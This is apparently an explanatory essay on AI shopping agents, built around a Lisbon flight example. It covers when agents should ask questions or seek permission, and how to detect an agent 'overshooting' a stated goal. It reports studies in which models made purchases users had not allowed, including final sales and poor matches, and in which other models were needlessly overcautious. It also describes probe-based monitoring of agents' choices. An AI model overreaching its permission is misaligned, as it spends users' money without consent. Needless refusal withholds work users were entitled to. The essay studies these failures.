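Even an agent that has studied the traveller's past trips closely will be unsure about some of her wishes. Asking her can resolve many of these doubts, but each question takes some of the attention she hoped to save by using an agent. The agent may also have to ask for permission to buy, even when it knows exactly which flight she would like best.

### What an answer is worth

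Suppose the agent has narrowed the Lisbon list to flight B, which has one stop and costs $246, and flight C, which is nonstop and costs $268. It hasn't learned how much the traveller would pay to avoid a stop, and it assigns equal probability to $60 and $0.

If the agent buys C without asking, she is $38 better off than with B if she minds stops, and $22 worse off if she doesn't. The average gain is $8, so C is the better guess. If the agent asks first, it can buy C if she minds stops and B if she doesn't, so she gains $38 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average of $19. Her answer is worth the difference, $11. The agent should ask if the interruption would bother her less than losing $11, and otherwise just buy C.

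The more confident the agent already is, the less it gains by asking:

| Chance that nonstop is worth $60 to her | Best guess | Average gain from guessing | Average gain after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | B | $0 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| 20% | B | $0 | $7.60 | $7.60 |
| 37% | C | $0.20 | $14.06 | $13.86 |
| 50% | C | $8 | $19 | $11 |
| 80% | C | $26 | $30.40 | $4.40 |
| 95% | C | $35 | $36.10 | $1.10 |

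The answer is worth most at about 37%, where B and C look equally good and the agent might as well toss a coin.

An answer is also worth less when a wrong guess would cost little. If C cost only $3 more than B, the answer at even odds would be worth $1.50. If a nonstop flight were worth either $30 or $60 to her, the agent should buy C in both cases, so the answer would be worth nothing even though the agent would still be unsure what she wants. But for a family of four with the same tastes, the answer to the original question would be worth $44.

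People also give unreliable answers about preferences they haven't thought through. If the traveller's answer is wrong one time in five, the agent gains only $13 on average by following it, and the question is worth $5 instead of $11.

Decision theorists worked out this kind of calculation in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted it for language models. The value of a question q is

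VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where b is what the agent currently believes about the user's wishes, V(b) is the expected value of the best choice given those beliefs, p(y) is the probability of answer y, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. In the Lisbon example, the sum is $19 and V(b) is $8. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, the cost of asking. When no question is worth more than c, it stops asking and acts.

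The language model estimates the probabilities itself. It lists what the user might want, predicts how she would answer the question in each case, and revises its estimate of what she wants for each possible answer. Dong and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which keeps the number of answers manageable.

They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two guessing games, a flight task and a shopping task. In the flight task, the agent saw which flights a person had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new ones that person would prefer. The shopping task used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and they removed details such as size and colour from the requests. Across tasks and penalties for asking questions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

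This method's main advantage is that it takes the stakes into account. In one game, the agent guessed an animal for 1 point, and in the other, it diagnosed a disease for 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking for longer about the disease. A rule such as "ask until you are 90% sure" would ignore the difference in stakes and require the same certainty for a honeymoon as for a phone cable.

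The method did worst when the penalty for asking a question was large. At the largest penalty tested in the guessing games, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method presumably overestimated how much its questions would help. A shopping agent with the same fault would ask too many questions of the people who most dislike being interrupted.

### One question or three

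Dong and colleagues charged the same amount for every question, but "Which size do you wear?" is less annoying than a request for a price that the agent could have looked up. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, proposed an attention cost that reflects this. The cost of one question is

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. An AI judge assigns both scores. A question gets a high v only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. A question with an r of 16 and a v of 8 costs 1.4 units, and the worst possible question costs 3.

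Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The v score alone matched their judgments 74% of the time, and the r score alone 57%, which is not reliably better than chance. People may therefore mind pointless questions more than wordy ones. However, the test favored v, because the conversations in each pair differed much more in v than in r. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations rather than answering questions themselves.

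Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per task. Exchanges required by the shop's rules, such as identity checks, didn't count toward the limit. The tasks came from retail, airline and telecom customer service and from WebShop, and AI models played the customers. In WebShop, the agent received a bare request such as "Find me milks & creams", and the simulated shopper revealed her dietary needs, package size and price limit only when asked.

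The table compares each limit with unlimited asking. Asking raises the task score above that of an agent that asks nothing, and "benefit kept" is the share of that gain that remains under the limit.

| Questions allowed | WebShop: attention cost saved | WebShop: benefit kept | WebShop: hidden requirements found | All four areas: attention cost saved | All four areas: benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
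| 1 | 33% | 93% | 26% | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 5% | 101% | 29% | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | −10% | 96% | 30% | 36% | 80% |
| No limit | – | – | 31% | – | – |

One question was nearly enough in WebShop partly because the agents combined several questions into one message, which typically asked about two of the hidden requirements. In the other three areas, one question kept only 20 to 35% of the benefit. A limit of three questions made WebShop agents slightly more of a burden than no limit, because mentioning the limit in their instructions led them to ask more.

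Each WebShop shopper had about seven hidden requirements, and agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. These agents asked 1.3 questions per task on average and scored 39 out of 100. A second or third question added little mainly because the agents didn't use it to find out much more, so the 93% doesn't mean that one question is enough for an agent to learn what a shopper wants.

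A feature meant to improve the questions made this worse. Before asking each question, the model checked it against a record of the user's earlier answers and dropped it if the answer was already there. Across the four areas, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss in score. In WebShop, however, the model treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. After reading which waist sizes a pair of trousers came in, it would drop the question about the shopper's own size. When Zhang and colleagues required the model to give a specific reason for dropping a question, the average score of three GPT models rose from 40 to 45.

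They also tried a version of Dong and colleagues' method under the same limits. For the same amount of user attention, it scored 4.6 points lower than just limiting the number of questions. But this version chose questions by how much they would reduce the agent's uncertainty, not by how much they would improve the purchase. A question about stops would rank the same whether C cost $3 or $22 more than B, so the poor result isn't evidence against the $11 calculation.

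Some models are much better at asking than others. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points of task score, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A sensible limit on questions therefore depends on the model as well as the user. On average, questions beyond the third added about two points per unit of the user's attention, so a limit of three suits people who would give up more than two points to save that much attention.

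These findings all come from simulated customers who volunteered no information beyond what they were asked. Real shoppers may add "and I hate landing at night" to an answer about price, in which case the agent would need to ask fewer questions.

### Asking for permission

Even if the agent is certain that the traveller would choose flight C, she may not want it to buy the ticket yet. Her boss may not have approved the holiday, or she may want to check the date with a friend in Lisbon. The agent can ask "Would you pay $22 more for a nonstop flight?" to choose well, and "Shall I buy flight C?" to avoid overreach, which means making a purchase she would have wanted to confirm or refuse.

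The same arithmetic applies to asking before buying. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she would refuse. Flight C is not refundable, so an unwanted ticket would cost her $268, and asking would save her $13.40 on average. If the ticket were fully refundable and canceling it took $10 worth of effort, asking would save her only 50 cents on average.

The agent can write, "Flight C is nonstop and costs $268. Flight B has one stop and costs $22 less. Shall I book C?" This single message lets the shopper refuse the purchase and also correct the agent if it has misjudged how much she minds a stop.

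To find out when people want an agent to ask first, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan wrote 270 short cases about buying clothes and booking hotels (*Preference Is Not Permission*, 2026). They based the clothing cases on Amazon customers who had repeatedly complained about the same thing, such as fit, and the hotel cases on complaints in Booking.com reviews.

Each series began with a case in which everything was favourable: the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information answered her usual concern, she could return it, the price was moderate and it was in stock. In most of the other cases, one thing changed. Four of the things that could change are reasons to hesitate even over an item she would like:

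- the evidence, when reviews disagree about her concern or don't mention it
- reversibility, when the item is a final sale or the hotel room non-refundable
- the price, as a share of the most she would let the agent spend on that kind of product
- urgency, when the item is about to sell out.

Other cases tested items that matched her taste poorly. The rest combined several changes, such as a final sale with missing evidence.

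Fifteen annotators imagined themselves as the shopper and chose whether the agent could buy automatically, had to confirm first, or could not buy. One annotator judged all 270 cases, and the others judged 60 each.

To measure overreach, number these levels 0, 1 and 2. If the agent goes to level a and the annotator allows level h, then

overreach = max(0, a − h) and overcaution = max(0, h − a)

averaged over all the judgments. An agent that buys when the annotator wanted to confirm first has overreached by 1. If the annotator wanted no purchase at all, it has overreached by 2.

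Even when everything was favourable, the annotators were cautious: they chose "buy automatically" 26 times out of 63, "confirm first" 33 times and "don't buy" 4 times. An agent that always bought in these cases would have an average overreach of 0.65. An agent that always asked would reduce that to 0.06 but have an overcaution of 0.41, because it would bother everyone who would have let it buy.

### What the models bought

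Shimizu and colleagues gave the cases to sixteen models from four companies. They told each model that the shopper had delegated the purchase and didn't want to be contacted unless necessary. They varied her instruction in five steps, from "Only buy if you are confident it is right for me" to "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself".

Under the three more permissive instructions, price made almost no difference until it passed the shopper's stated ceiling. The models went ahead with 91 to 99% of otherwise favourable purchases, whether the price was 12% of the ceiling or 90%. At 120% of the ceiling, they bought less than 1% of the time.

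This helps people who state their real limits, but the Lisbon traveller wrote $400 when she meant $300. An agent that treats all prices under $400 alike would be as willing to buy flight D for $389 as flight C for $268, and would have no reason to ask her first.

The models also bought 89% of the items they had been told were a poor match for the shopper's taste. Annotators would have allowed the purchase in 29% of their judgments, but they wanted the agent to confirm first in 47% and rejected the purchase in 24%. The models usually judged, correctly, that the product information answered the shopper's main concern, such as fit, but then bought clothes she would probably dislike.

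The models were more careful when the evidence was weak, but they still bought about 40% of such items under the most permissive instruction. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had noted that the evidence was missing or conflicting. The instruction made even more difference for final sales. The models held back on 92% of final-sale clothes under the most cautious instruction and 17% under the most permissive one. The annotators agreed with each other most about these cases, and nearly all wanted to confirm first.

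Models rarely asked the shopper first. When a suspiciously cheap item came from a seller with no ratings, they almost always bought or declined it on their own.

With the most permissive instruction, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and two open-weight models had average overreach above 0.85 on clothes. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models overreached least but were the most overcautious. Some of the overreach comes from models following the instruction, because the annotators' judgments stayed the same whatever the instruction was. A shopper who says "just buy it" has given more permission than the annotators did, so an agent that follows her instruction has a defence.

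### A line that differs from person to person

The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people judging the same case gave the same answer 71% of the time for final sales, but only 34% of the time for poor matches. So there may be no single correct level of caution to build into every agent.

Some of this disagreement seems to come from stable personal differences. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each annotator's judgments. With 30 to 40 judgments per person, the models predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a new case with a median accuracy of about 79%, ranging from 61 to 93% across annotators. Models fitted to other people's judgments were much worse at predicting how far each annotator would let the agent go. Personal models also did better than choosing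 the best of 80 combinations of AI model and instruction.

However, the 79% accuracy is less impressive given that always guessing each person's more common answer would be right about 68% of the time. The version that best balanced the two kinds of mistake had a precision of 65%, meaning that when it predicted a person would allow an automatic purchase, it was wrong about one time in three. That is too often for an agent that can charge a credit card, though a company could make the rule stricter and have the agent ask more questions.

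What the agent learns about one kind of product may not help with another. A model fitted to one person's judgments about either clothes or hotels correctly predicted 83 to 91% of that person's judgments in the same category, but only 31 or 32% in the other, about the same as guessing randomly among the three options. That person was a member of the research team and the only annotator who judged every case, so the result may not hold for other people.

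We don't know how consistent the annotators were, because no annotator judged the same case twice. Random answers would be hard to predict, so the disagreement between annotators can't all be noise, but some of it could come from unclear cases or changes of mind. The annotators were acquaintances of the research team who imagined themselves as shoppers, with no money at risk. Two were study authors who supplied 30% of the judgments, although removing those judgments didn't change the main results.

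Forty judgments are a lot to ask for before the first purchase, but an agent could collect them gradually by asking before each purchase and recording the user's answer. It would also have to note whether she refused because she disliked the item or because she didn't want the agent to buy it without asking.

### A second opinion on the evidence

Shimizu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that works without personal data. Before a purchase goes through, a separate, cheaper AI model reads the product information and the shopper's main concern. If the information doesn't address the concern, the agent asks the shopper to confirm instead of buying.

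This stopped every purchase made on weak evidence, for all sixteen models and all five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase. It needlessly interrupted only 2% of purchases where the evidence was good. Relying on each agent's own reading of the evidence, instead of a separate model's, would have caught only 60% of the bad purchases.

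The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. Shimizu and colleagues wrote the product information to be clearly adequate or clearly inadequate, and they applied the check to decisions they had already recorded. Real product pages are longer and vaguer, and sellers write them to reassure shoppers. The check also tests only whether there is enough evidence. It would let through a final sale or an item the shopper would hate, as long as the page had enough information about the fit.

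They then gave the agents a short list of each annotator's own rules, derived from that person's judgments, such as "confirm first when non-returnable". The list reduced how often the models bought when the annotator had not allowed it, from 39–87% of those cases to 11–48%. The agents also became more cautious and missed 36% of the purchases they could have made automatically, up from 15%. Because the rules came from the same cases the agents were tested on, the results show how well agents follow a person's rules, but not how well those rules would suit new purchases.

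### Rules that people write themselves

Letting users write the agent's permission rules would be simpler. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The agent added the other seven on its own initiative, including $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

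One group of users approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act.

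| | Approved every action | AI model filtered actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Total time spent on decisions, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than people who reviewed every action, by about 20 percentage points. They also did worse than the AI filter, but that difference was smaller and less certain. They saw fewer requests for approval, but writing the rules took time, so they didn't reliably save time overall.

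The agent followed the rules, but 114 of the 140 rules were "ask first", so most of them left the decision to the person. The agent took 148 unrequested actions in this group, and the person had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

It isn't clear why these people approved so much. The comparison leaves out anyone whose rules had already decided the matter, but for spending that was only 4 of the 35 people. Even if all four had refused the insurance, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 35% of those asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that anything still reaching them had passed some kind of check. The groups were small and the money was imaginary, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

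The categories were also too broad for shopping. Banning all spending would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the insurance and the lounge pass. A limit of $40 per purchase would have allowed all three. A rule that separated them would have to refer to the task, such as "buy only what I asked for, and check with me about extras".

Shimizu and colleagues' factors suggest other rules of this kind, such as "ask before any final sale". An agent could propose a rule after seeing several of the user's decisions, and the user would only have to accept or reject it. This would address the problem Yan found, that people seem reluctant to commit to a broad rule before they know which cases it will cover.

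### Approval as a reflex

In Yan's study, the people whose agent asked before every purchase were the best protected, but their whole session lasted about 11 minutes. The same arrangement could work much less well over months of grocery orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear down people's scrutiny until they approve by reflex.

An agent that asks less often could protect its user better. Suppose, using invented rates, that it makes 100 purchases for her in a year, and she would refuse 5 of them if she were paying attention. If it asks about all 100, she might get into the habit of tapping "yes" and catch only 40% of the bad ones, so 3 go through. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest, which include 4 of the 5 bad ones, she might catch 90% of those it shows her. An average of 1.4 bad purchases would then go through, including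 the one it never asked about. Asking less protects her better only if the agent can tell which purchases are risky and she pays closer attention when it asks less.

Some evidence suggests that software can predict which requests a person would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of people's decisions about sharing personal data, describes a model that was right 85% of the time overall and 94% when it was confident. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, accuracy was 67%, and one to four examples raised it by almost 11 points. An agent could use such a model to proceed when it is confident and ask when it isn't. But people tended to make similar choices about data, whereas Shimizu and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about purchases, so predicting purchases may take more examples from each person.

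The agent can also check whether its user is still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices. A shopping agent could occasionally ask the traveller to approve a flight that lands at two in the morning, with no intention of buying it. If she approves it in half a second, her approvals no longer protect her from bad purchases. She may not enjoy the test, so the agent should use it rarely and warn her in advance that it might test her.

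## How to tell that an agent has overshot

If a traveller approves flight A without noticing when it lands, the agent has her permission but has still bought her a bad flight. It has overshot by giving up too much, such as a convenient arrival time, to get a low price.

To make this precise, let f be the stated objective, here the price, and let U be the option's overall value to her, price included. An agent that bought option x overshot if it could have bought some feasible option y for which

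f(x) < f(y) but U(x) < U(y)

An agent has overshot if it buys x when x fits the user's request better than y but she would rather have y. Choosing flight A overshoots because C costs more and she still prefers it. Choosing B overshoots slightly, since it leaves her $18 worse off than C would. The loss from A can't be given in dollars because she would refuse a 19-hour trip at any fare. Choosing D is a different mistake, because the agent pays more and gets nothing she wanted in return.

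Agents can also fail in ways that call for other evidence:

| Fault | Lisbon example | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Overshooting | Buying A when C was on sale | Which of the two she would have chosen |
| Overreach | Buying C before her boss has approved the holiday | What she had allowed the agent to do |
| Breaking a hard constraint | Buying a $450 ticket | The request |
| Searching too long | Spending $10 on computing to cut the fare by $2 | The agent's running costs |

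Buying A is overshooting even if the user approves it first, although her approval means the agent hasn't overreached. Buying C too soon is overreaching but not overshooting. Overshooting is hard to detect because some of the evidence is wishes she never stated.

### Full marks for flight A

Tests like COMPASS score only the hard constraints and the shortfall on the stated objective, which is $0 for A and $56 for C.

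An engineer who taught the agent to avoid 19-hour trips would see its shortfall rise from $0 to at least $34, and might undo the improvement. The score still helps find agents that miss cheap flights, but it doesn't measure duration, so it can't distinguish an agent that serves the traveller well from one that searches badly. A test can penalize flight A only if it records something the user didn't mention, as *ACCORD* does with its soft preferences.

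### What twelve hours are worth

Before it pays, the agent can work out what its choice implies about the value of her time. If x is the cheaper, slower flight and y the dearer, faster one, the implied rate is

(price of y − price of x) / (hours for x − hours for y)

A costs $56 less than C but takes 12 hours longer, so buying A saves her about $4.70 for each extra hour. The agent can compare that with her past choices. Suppose she once paid $45 extra for a flight that was three hours shorter, and another time refused to pay $90 extra to save three hours. An hour is then worth between $15 and $30 to her, so $4.70 is far too low.

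Calculating the rate for each step up in price shows which flight suits which traveller, if only price and time matter:

| Change | Extra cost | Hours saved | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | $34 | 8 | $4.25 |
| From B to C | $22 | 4 | $5.50 |
| From C to D | $121 | 0 | – |

Someone who values an hour at less than $4.25 should take A. Between $4.25 and $5.50 she should take B, and above that C. The last row shows the opposite mistake, since the $121 buys a right to a refund but no time.

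The $4.70 figure also makes flight A look better than it is, because it leaves out every drawback except the extra hours. The traveller's dislike of stops makes A $24 worse than C even before she counts those hours.

Her past choices are an uncertain guide. The flight she paid $45 more for may also have left at a better time, her employer may have paid for it, or she may never have seen the slower one. The nineteenth hour of a journey is probably worse than the eighth, so no single rate fits every trip. A student may also be willing to wait in an airport to save $4.70 an hour. If the rate is low, the agent should therefore ask her rather than reject the flight. It could write, "Flight A saves $56 and takes 12 hours longer than C," and she could judge the trade even if the agent knew nothing about her past.

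### The worst flight in some unmentioned way

The exchange-rate check requires two attributes that the agent can compare. A cruder check is to look for options that rank near the bottom on any attribute the user didn't mention. Flight A, for example, is the longest of the four flights, has the most stops and is the only one that lands at night.

One flight on any list has to be the longest, so the agent needs a larger comparison group, such as all flights on the route over the past few months. Even then, a single flag means little. If the agent checks 20 independent attributes and flags each one on which a flight is in the worst 5%, most ordinary flights will get at least one flag. Only about 8% will get three or more, so three flags are a better reason to pause. But real attributes are often correlated. Flights with more stops take longer and more often arrive at odd hours, so flight A's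 three flags may be little stronger evidence than one.

The check is more informative over many purchases. Of 200 flight bookings, about 10 should fall in the slowest 5% by chance. If 60 do, the agent is trading its users' time for something, probably a lower price. Those users may have wanted that trade, since people who ask for the cheapest flight tend to accept slower ones. It would be fairer to compare the agent's choices with those of people who made the same kind of request and then picked a flight themselves.

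Neither check can detect a problem that is missing from the data. A seller's fake camera looks normal in every column.

### Moving one attribute at a time

A developer can test for the same fault before customers use the agent. The developer asks for the cheapest flight, changes one flight attribute that the request doesn't mention, and checks whether the agent picks a different flight.

Suppose the list contains only a $212 flight and a $268 flight, both nonstop with daytime landings. The $268 flight always takes 7 hours, while the tester lengthens the $212 flight from 8 hours to 30. If the agent still buys the $212 flight at 30 hours, it is ignoring duration. If it switches to the $268 flight at 14 hours, it is treating the seven hours saved as worth $56, or $8 an hour, which the tester can compare with what the intended users would pay to save an hour. Buecheler and colleagues used the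 same method to put a price on a line of advertising praise.

The tester has to shuffle the order of the flights and repeat each trial, because some agents favour a particular position on the page and most give answers that vary from trial to trial. The tester also has to try several flight durations, because an agent that reacts to one extra hour may not react much more to ten extra hours, as Cherep and colleagues found with price and ratings.

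An agent is sometimes right to make the same choice after an attribute changes. The Lisbon traveller doesn't care about refunds, so her agent should buy C whether or not it is refundable. Changing one attribute at a time also misses problems with combinations. An agent might be right to accept either an 11-hour trip or a landing just after six in the morning, but wrong to accept a trip with both.

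### A warning from inside the model

An agent's bad choice doesn't show whether it misjudged the options or judged them correctly and still chose badly. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked inside three open models to tell these failures apart. One of their settings was WebShop, which scores an agent from 0 to 1 on how well its purchase matches the shopping instruction.

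To estimate how good it was to click on each product, researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final scores. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activations to predict which of two products has the higher average. In 40 to 44% of decisions, the model chose the worse product while the probe picked the better one. The reverse happened in only 8 to 13%.

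If the probe served as an alarm that went off whenever it disagreed with the model's choice, those results would give it the following record:

| Model | Chose the worse product | Alarm after a bad choice | Alarm after a good choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 86% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 89% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 79% | 19% |

This looks promising, but these models were wrong about half the time. Suppose a better agent makes 1,000 purchases, of which 50 are bad, and the alarm works as it did for the first model. It would catch 43 of the bad purchases but also go off for about 160 good ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. That might be good enough to trigger an automatic recheck, but a person would soon find the false alarms annoying.

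The probe's information can also improve the choices. Luo and colleagues learned how activations normally change when one product is better than another, then added that change. This raised the average score of the largest model from 0.36 to 0.45, and those of the other two by 0.03 and 0.04. Pushing the activations in the probe's own direction had little consistent effect.

The main difficulty with using the probe to detect overshooting is that the "value" it predicts is how well a purchase will match the instruction. If the instruction says "cheapest", flight A is a good match, and the alarm would go off when the agent bought C. Developers would have to fit the probe to users' judgments of whole purchases instead. An agent that buys A may have some internal sign that the traveller will hate the trip, since text about travel contains many complaints about long layovers, but the WebShop experiment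 doesn't test this.

The probe also has practical limits. It covers clicks on products but not the searches that bring them up, and ranking products by the words they share with the request was already a strong baseline. It also requires access to the model's activations, so a company could use it to monitor its own agent, but an outside auditor usually couldn't.

### Corrections, cancellations and ratings

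After a purchase, the clearest sign of overshooting is a correction that costs the user money. If the traveller swaps A for C and pays the extra $56, she has shown that the difference is worth at least that much to her. A swap ten minutes after booking is better evidence than one three weeks later, because the early swap probably means she disliked the flight, while the later one may be due to a new meeting.

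Cancellations are a less clear sign of overshooting, because people fall ill or change their plans. An agent may also reserve an acceptable room while it looks for a better one, then cancel the first when the search succeeds. Trusted Agents' *Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans*, a newsletter post for the travel industry, considers what would happen if software held a tenth of all demand as cancellable options. The cheapest tickets often can't be cancelled for a refund, so a traveller stuck with flight A may simply take it, and cancellations may be rarest where overshooting is worst.

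Returns have the same bias, since few people send back a bad $12 kettle. Return figures also vary with the season and the data source. Adobe's *Holiday Shopping Season Drove a Record $257.8 Billion Online* (2026) put online returns for the 2025 season 1.2% below the previous year's, with one in seven falling between December 26 and 31. Yet Chain Store Age's *Return rates sharply increased during 2025 holiday season* reported a 41% rise in return rates, using data from Seel, a post-purchase services company. With baselines this far apart, a return rate for agents would mean little without a rate for ordinary customers buying similar things from the same shops.

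Ratings let the agent compare the satisfaction it predicted with the satisfaction the user reports. The optimizer's curse makes some disappointment normal, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the agent pushed too hard on price. People with strong feelings are also more likely to leave ratings, and a user who never learns about flight C may give flight B the top rating.

An experiment could remove much of this confusion. With users' consent, a company could have its agent buy the cheapest feasible product for a random half of their household orders and the best product within their inferred limits for the other half. Illness, gifts and bad moods would affect both halves about equally. If the cheapest products saved $2 on average but led to more returns and lower ratings, the company could judge whether the saving was worth it.

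### Few figures on agents' purchases

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published return, refund or dispute rates for purchases made by AI agents. The nearest figure comes from an Adobe survey reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), in which 69% of respondents said they were less likely to return something they had bought with an AI assistant's help. That figure is self-reported, and most respondents presumably chose and paid for the product themselves.

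One reason for the gap is that such purchases are new. In June, panellists in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) agreed that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. OpenAI's wallet reached its first users in mid-November, and *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported that the wallet was extended to some cheaper subscriptions on December 4. These users confirm each order, so a return partly reflects their own decision to approve it.

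The records also make agents' purchases hard to count. When a cardholder disputes a payment and wins, the bank reverses it, which is called a chargeback. Apgar's *Chargebacks*, a report sponsored by Mastercard, put the total for 2025 at $34 billion but didn't separate agents' purchases from people's. Banks label each dispute with a reason code, but according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a vendor's newsletter from mid-2026, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides had a code for agents. Dispute files had no place to record what the user asked for or why the agent chose one option over another, and an investigator would need that information to recognise overshooting.

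Shops are preparing for such disputes anyway. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reported that in late November Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, began supplying new evidence for agents' orders to help merchants fight chargebacks. This suggests that merchants expect disputes, but it doesn't show how many they have had.

The company behind the agent may not find out when a user returns a purchase. Under OpenAI's arrangement, businesses keep control of returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The agent can't learn from a return unless the shop or the user reports it.

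### When the purchase matches the request

Even good dispute figures would be a poor measure of overshooting, because which complaints count depends on the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that people who disliked an agent's flight times or connections would turn to returns and chargebacks. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the user stated, but the user has only one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that she never authorized the purchase, because any traveller wants a ticket she can use.

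Her chances depend partly on her card. Goodwin explains that in the United States, a debit payment counts as authorized if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the payment went beyond what she intended. The rules for credit cards also let her dispute goods or services that she did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. Somebody who merely dislikes the agent's choice therefore has a reason to call it a failed delivery. The same bad flight could lead to a dispute on a credit card but not on a debit card, and the stated reason could be wrong in either case.

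Other people won't complain, because they expect to lose. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a local news report from October 2026, reported a warning from several large banks that customers may have to pay when an agent they authorized misunderstands them.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express says it will protect eligible customers when a registered agent's purchase differs from the intent they confirmed, which would cover some of these mistakes. Customers must first try to return the purchase, and a claim may fail if the intent was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".

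"Cheapest" is easy to verify, so the Lisbon request would probably meet that last condition. But flight A is the cheapest, so the terms, read literally, would give the traveller no claim if the agent bought it. Buying the better flight, C, would count as deviating from her intent. A company that trained its agent to avoid successful claims would therefore teach it to buy A. To prevent that, the user would have to confirm a fuller intent, such as "the cheapest flight under 12 hours that lands in the daytime".

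### When users rein in the agent

Users also show what they think of an agent by how much they let it do. They may lower its spending limit after a bad purchase or let it buy without asking after several good ones. These changes don't necessarily show how good the agent's last decision was.

*Modeling Assistant’s Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design* (Altshuler and Sarne, 2018) studied such changes in an investment game with 679 people recruited online. Each player started with $100 of play money and decided in each of 20 rounds how much to give an agent, which put it all into one of eight stocks. Players knew the range of returns for every stock, but after each round they saw only their profit or loss, not which stock the agent had picked. The more play money they accumulated, the larger their real bonus.

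One agent always picked the stock with the highest expected return. The other, which the researchers called adaptive, gave equal weight to the expected return and to how much money the player would probably let it invest in the next round. It predicted that amount from the behaviour of 495 earlier players. Returns varied more in the second of the two sets of stocks.

| | Highest expected return | Adaptive |
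|---|---|---|
| Share of money entrusted, first set | 54% | 64% |
| Share of money entrusted, second set | 41% | 77% |

Players began by entrusting slightly less than 60% of their money to either agent. The share then gradually fell for the agent that maximized expected return and rose for the adaptive one, which started with safer stocks and moved to riskier ones as players came to trust it. Players also earned more with the adaptive agent because they invested more of their money. About twice as many said they were satisfied with the adaptive agent as with the maximizing one for the first set of stocks, and three to four times as many for the second. Satisfaction did not always rise with profit, since players using the maximizing agent earned more from the second set than from the first but liked the agent less.

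Altshuler and Sarne conclude that people punish an agent for bad outcomes even when its decisions were optimal. If they are right, a traveller might cut her agent's budget because a storm delayed flight C. An agent that took the cut as a complaint about its choice might avoid C next time.

Another possible explanation is that the players disliked losing money along the way, even though their bonus depended only on the total. The first agent would then have overshot, because it maximized expected return and ignored a dislike of losses that nobody had told it about. The players would have been giving it accurate feedback when they took money away from it. The game doesn't show which explanation is right, because the stock with the best average return was also risky.

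Shopping makes it easier to separate criticism of the agent's decision from disappointment with the outcome, because the buyer can see what the agent chose. The agent could see Flight A's landing time when it bought the ticket, but it could not see the storm that delayed Flight C. If the buyer restricts the agent and complains about something it could have known, she is probably criticizing the decision. If she complains about the storm, the agent should not change its estimate of her tastes.

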